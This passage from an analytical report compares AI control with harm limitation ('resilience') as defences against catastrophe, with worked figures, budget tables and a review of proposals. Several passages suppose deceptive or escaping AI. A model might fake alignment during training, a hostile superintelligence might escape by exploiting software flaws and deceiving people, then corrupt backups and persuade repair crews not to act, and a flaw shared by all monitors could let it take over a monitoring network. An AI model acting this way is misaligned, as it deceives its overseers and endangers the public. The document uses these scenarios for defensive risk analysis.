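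Their value depends on how bad the worst outcomes are compared with extinction. Suppose that control fails one time in ten, and that one failure in fifty is a near miss. Count an ordinary extinction as 1 unit of harm and a near miss as 100:

expected harm = 0.1 × (0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 100) = 0.298

If backup goals turn half of the near misses into ordinary extinctions, this falls to

0.1 × (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100) = 0.199

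That is a third less, although control fails as often as before. For someone who thinks a near miss is only twice as bad as extinction, backup goals reduce the expected harm by just 1 per cent. Gloor wrote the paper for an organisation that prioritises preventing suffering, but he expects people with almost any values to welcome such measures, or at least not to object.

Careless developers are the least likely to adopt them, as Gloor acknowledges. MIRI's view of alignment raises a more basic difficulty. If nobody can reliably give a superintelligence any particular goal, a backup goal may fail for the same reason as the main one. Gloor's proposal needs less than full alignment, because developers would only have to steer a system away from the worst outcomes. That should be easier, but it still requires some control over the system's goals.

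## How should effort be divided between the two approaches?

A backup goal is a second layer of protection that a developer hopes will work if the first fails. Governments can use harm limitation in the same way, as a backup to control. It adds less safety if whatever defeats control also defeats harm limitation.

Suppose that control fails 10 per cent of the time and harm limitation fails 20 per cent of the time. A disaster reaches its full size only if both fail:

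chance that both fail = chance that control fails × chance that harm limitation fails when control has failed

If the failures are independent, the chance that both layers fail is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, or 2 per cent. If whatever defeats control also defeats harm limitation in 80 per cent of cases, the chance is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, or 8 per cent. The full disaster is then four times as likely, even though each layer may be just as reliable on its own.

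### Which failures go together

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives a more extreme example. Ten safety techniques that each fail 10 per cent of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but once in ten times if they always failed under the same conditions.

They then compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. The three techniques that are easiest to add to today's models, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, shared almost all their weaknesses. For example, all three might fail if a model learned early in training to pretend to be aligned. The comparison is theoretical and tentative, but it suggests that a company using all three is less protected than it would be if their weaknesses were different.

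Dung and Mai would often fund research on a technique that fails under different conditions from existing ones, even if it is less reliable. The same reasoning favours harm limitation, because measures such as hospital fuel reserves can still help if a model deceives its developers.

When a criminal uses an open-weight model, the link between the failure of control and any failure of protections such as backups and respirators is fairly weak. Control failed because a company published the weights, and publishing them didn't damage those protections. The criminal can use the model to look for badly prepared targets, so the failures aren't fully independent, but his limited time and money restrict that search.

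The link between losing control of an AI and failing to limit the damage is much stronger with a hostile superintelligence. If it got past its developers by finding software flaws and deceiving people, it could use the same skills to corrupt the backups and persuade repair crews not to act. The link is also strong if the defences run on the same AI model that has gone wrong.

An outside event can also make two layers fail together. In the deadliest accident in aviation history, two planes collided on a runway. An attack at another airport had diverted so many flights there that planes had to taxi on the runway used for take-off. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg) uses this case to argue that governments should also protect the conditions on which their defences depend. A war between the United States and China, for instance, could both end cooperation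 on AI inspections and use up medical supplies.

### Splitting a budget

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience (in a narrower sense than elsewhere in this report) lets humanity survive and recover. The chance of extinction from a particular risk is

p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that the catastrophe starts, g the chance that it then becomes global, and e the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone. Halving any of the three halves p. A government should therefore ask which one it can halve most cheaply, even if another would fall by more percentage points.

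A probability close to 100 per cent is often hard to halve. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, the damage will almost certainly be global, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would spend money on deflecting asteroids and securing food instead of on trying to keep the damage from becoming global. Someone who thinks a superintelligence would defeat nearly any response could make the same argument for spending on control.

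For most risks, they would divide a large budget among all three layers, because the cheapest improvements to each come first. As an invented example, suppose a government has $4 billion. The first billion spent on control halves its chance of failure, the second cuts what remains by a quarter, the third by an eighth and the fourth by a sixteenth. Spending on harm limitation works equally well if the failures are independent. If they are linked, its first billion cuts the chance of failure by only a tenth, the second by a twentieth, and so on. Starting from the 2 and 8 per cent above, the chance that both fail becomes:

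| Control | Harm limitation | Independent failures | Linked failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 billion | $0 | 0.62% | 2.46% |
| $3 billion | $1 billion | 0.33% | 2.36% |
| $2 billion | $2 billion | 0.28% | 2.57% |
| $1 billion | $3 billion | 0.33% | 3.33% |
| $0 | $4 billion | 0.62% | 6.59% |

If the two approaches fail independently, an even split leaves less than half as much risk as spending everything on one approach. If their failures are linked, the government does best to spend three-quarters on control, though the risk differs little across the first three rows. Someone who considers the two cases equally likely should choose the split in the second row.

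Nobody knows the real rates of improvement, but the example shows why the first billion spent on a neglected approach can be worth more than the fourth billion spent on a favoured one, even when the neglected approach works less well.

### Four beliefs that change the division

| Belief about | Favours control | Favours harm limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of takeoff | Superintelligence follows human-level AI within days or weeks | The rise takes years |
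| The larger threat | Misaligned systems | People who misuse AI |
| Spread of dangerous models | A few companies keep them for years | Anyone can download them within months |
| Limits on developers | States can detect and stop violations | States can't, or won't |

A fast takeoff would leave no time to refit buildings or replace a hospital's computers, so such preparations would help only if they were already finished. It would also weaken many methods of controlling AI. Dung and Mai judged that very large or sudden jumps in capability could defeat at least four of the seven techniques they examined, mostly because the people or older AI systems supervising a new system could no longer judge its work. Someone who expects a fast takeoff should therefore favour measures that prevent it, such as a halt or a limit on automated AI research, over better training methods alone.

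The division of effort depends partly on whether misuse or misalignment is the larger threat. If it is misuse, there is more reason to invest in harm limitation, because the two approaches are less likely to fail together and the same preparations work against attackers who don't use AI. Misalignment favours control, at least once systems are capable enough to attack the defences too, because both approaches are then more likely to fail together.

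Restricting an AI capability gets harder as matching it gets cheaper, as Toner argued. The number of developers can grow quickly. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that 29 organisations had by 2024 trained 56 models with more computing power than OpenAI's GPT-3, a leading model of 2020.

How to divide effort depends partly on whether states can enforce limits on AI development. A country can protect its own hospitals alone, but it needs other countries' agreement to halt AI development worldwide. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) models two states racing to deploy a technology that endangers both. It examines how their willingness to cut corners depends on who knows more, how much performance they lose by making the technology safer, and how hostile they are to each other. Safety methods that sacrifice less performance, or better relations between states, could therefore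 improve the prospects for enforcement.

A person who expects a fast takeoff by a misaligned system, and also thinks states can't enforce limits, believes that control is necessary but unavailable. More generators wouldn't help much in that scenario. The best use of money may then be to make limits easier to enforce, for example by paying for better ways to verify what data centres are doing.

Governments can act before settling all four questions. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) reported on a January meeting at which members of Congress and outside experts discussed "no-regrets" actions against misuse, proliferation and loss of control. A tested procedure for shutting down a data centre seems a good candidate because it could be useful under most combinations of answers, though it would do little against a model that had already spread.

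### Where the approaches help and hinder each other

The budget example treats the two approaches as separate, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that their own analysis leaves out interactions between layers. Some of these interactions are helpful. For example, delaying a model's release gives hospitals time to repair their software, and stocking hospitals with generators lets officials shut down a dangerous system sooner.

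Gruetzemacher also considers resilience politically easier than a pause because it does not require anyone to slow AI development. But governments have neglected resilience, which suggests that being easier to support does not necessarily make it easier to carry out.

The two approaches also compete for money and people. A security engineer who spends a year testing the grid agent for hidden goals can't spend that year separating the electricity company's networks. An emergency measure can also damage another defence. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of traffic restrictions that slow a pandemic but delay research on a treatment. Similarly, shutting down data centres to stop a rogue system might also shut down the models helping engineers repair the software it attacks.

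### Whether preparation makes people reckless

A more serious conflict would arise if developers took greater risks because society was better prepared. Economists call this moral hazard when someone else bears part of the losses. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. The philosophers' doomed climber and the levee effect raise the same worry.

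It's possible to work out how much recklessness would cancel the benefit. If preparation reduces the harm from each failure by a fraction f, expected harm stays the same when failures become

1 ÷ (1 − f) times as likely

If preparation halves the harm from each failure, failures would have to become twice as likely to cancel the benefit. If it reduces the harm by a tenth, an 11 per cent increase in their likelihood is enough.

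The margin is much smaller if preparation helps only with ordinary disasters while recklessness makes extinction more likely. In the earlier invented example, pandemics accounted for 10,000 expected deaths and extinction for 800,000. Halving the deaths from pandemics would prevent 5,000 expected deaths, but that benefit would be lost if developers became slightly more careless and the chance of extinction rose from 0.01 per cent to about 0.01006 per cent.

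Experiments can test whether people react this way, and some of the most relevant concern solar geoengineering, the idea of cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight into space. It would limit some of the harm from carbon emissions without reducing them, and critics fear that discussing it will weaken efforts to cut emissions.

Experiments on climate policy give little support to the fear that having a way to limit damage weakens efforts at prevention. *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering* had groups play a game in which they could cut emissions, use geoengineering or do both, and found no evidence of this moral hazard. *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support* (Antoan, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) found that balanced information about geoengineering didn't lower average support for cutting emissions. In a Facebook experiment with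 about 340,000 people, messages about geoengineering or removing carbon from the air mostly made no difference to support for an environmental charity.

This is fairly reassuring about the public, but less so about AI companies, which, unlike people reading a message on Facebook, may gain billions of dollars by releasing a product six months earlier. Competition can make people take risks even when nobody has protected them. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and paid better. They often chose unsafe development, even in the version where their own risk could reach 90 per cent.

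Better control can encourage risk-taking too. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a breakthrough that gives every company the knowledge to make its AI safer. Several years later, the systems they release may be just as dangerous as before, because companies can use the extra safety to push performance further. So moral hazard is a reason to keep existing limits in place when either control or preparation improves, but not a good reason to prefer control.

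### Proposals for combining the two

Peterson, Miller and Duettmann proposed a decentralised approach built on secure computers in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2017). They argued that even if the first AGI were perfectly contained, other people would soon learn to build their own and release them. After that, only the rules enforced by other computer systems would limit an AGI, and those rules would be no stronger than the security of the machines enforcing them.

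They pointed out that most of the necessary techniques had existed since the 1960s and 1970s. One is capability-based security, in which a program can use only the files and connections that somebody has specifically given it. This would be one way to confine the grid agent to a single district.

The main obstacle to adopting secure software is the trillions of dollars already invested in less secure software. Peterson and colleagues would let secure systems grow alongside the old ones and gradually replace them, as personal computers did with mainframes. They compare this to building codes that require owners to strengthen a building against earthquakes when they renovate it. They considered the American power grid the most urgent place to start.

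One proposal would add a network of automatic monitors to defend against weapons made with advanced biotechnology or nanotechnology. The monitors would also watch one another, and the network would act physically against any that malfunctioned. They would reveal information to people only when something crossed an agreed threshold. The network's design would be open, so that no government had to trust another's secret equipment.

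This would reduce the danger of one government abusing its power, but the network itself would effectively hold a monopoly on force. A superintelligence that found a flaw common to all the monitors could take over the network. Peterson and colleagues admit that adoption is also a problem. They expected organisations to respond to a major breach by spending more on familiar methods that don't work. Claude's proofs for 123 software libraries show that secure software is getting cheaper to produce, but hospitals and electricity companies still have to install it.

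In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, one of three newer RAND proposals, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that to benefit from AI, people need arrangements for living alongside it that let them keep meaningful control over their lives, and enough stability between rival powers to build those arrangements. This implies that the two approaches have to proceed together. Hospitals and electricity companies can't finish years of preparation during a war, and a treaty that prevents war doesn't by itself keep people from becoming dependent on AI.

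*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Yuan, 2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, finds that the United States and China share an interest in "avoiding futures where their capacity ...". This shared interest is a plausible basis for talks, but the two governments could accept it and still disagree about who should inspect whose data centres.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) relies more on harm limitation. It proposes that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without racing to AGI or restricting progress towards it. This could make a surprise attack less tempting. But the strategy addresses hostile states, so it would need additional controls to deal with a misaligned system built in the United States.

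The third gives countries a selfish reason to prepare. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that the country that gains most from AI may be the one that loses least to accidents and misuse, even if it gets advanced AI later. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI brings the leading country $100 billion a year in benefits and costs it $98 billion in damage. A rival starts five years later, with the same benefits and 5 per cent less damage:

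leader's net benefit = 100 − 98 = $2 billion a year
rival's net benefit = 100 − 0.95 × 98 = $6.9 billion a year

The leader is $10 billion ahead when the rival starts, but the rival catches up in about two years. The result depends on damage being nearly as large as the benefits. If damage were only $10 billion a year, the rival would need about 900 years to catch up.

Jackson thinks resilience matters more as AI accidents become more severe and spread more easily between countries. He found that the American, Chinese and European AI strategies all include some risk management but don't treat it as a source of national advantage. His argument covers disasters short of human extinction, so it supports spending on preparation but doesn't show that a country can spend less on control.

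### Money for resilience

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, made one of the largest public commitments on 24 March 2026, when it pledged to grant at least $1 billion (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*). It had granted $7.6 million in 2024, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*.

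Only part of the new money is for resilience. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor, the foundation's chair, says it will spend the $1 billion over the following year on life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience, and community programmes. Some of it counts towards an earlier $25 billion commitment, which the foundation divides between life sciences and AI resilience. Taylor doesn't say how much of either sum is for resilience.

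The resilience programme also covers more than harm limitation. Its first priorities are biosecurity, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on children. Better detection of outbreaks would limit harm, but independent model testing and safety research are mainly ways to control AI systems directly. If the programme received a quarter of the $1 billion and divided it equally among these three priorities, biosecurity would get about $83 million.

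Jackson puts American investment in developing advanced AI at hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Even the foundation's whole $1 billion is at most half a per cent of that.

Government spending is harder to add up, because much of what would limit harm from AI is funded from the budgets for hospitals, power grids and public health. Climate policy offers a rough comparison. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development that 27 per cent of climate finance goes to adaptation, and most of the rest goes to cutting emissions. The similarity to the three-to-one split in the budget example is a coincidence. The right share for AI depends on the four beliefs. A government that wanted to follow any split would first have to count what it already spends on each approach.
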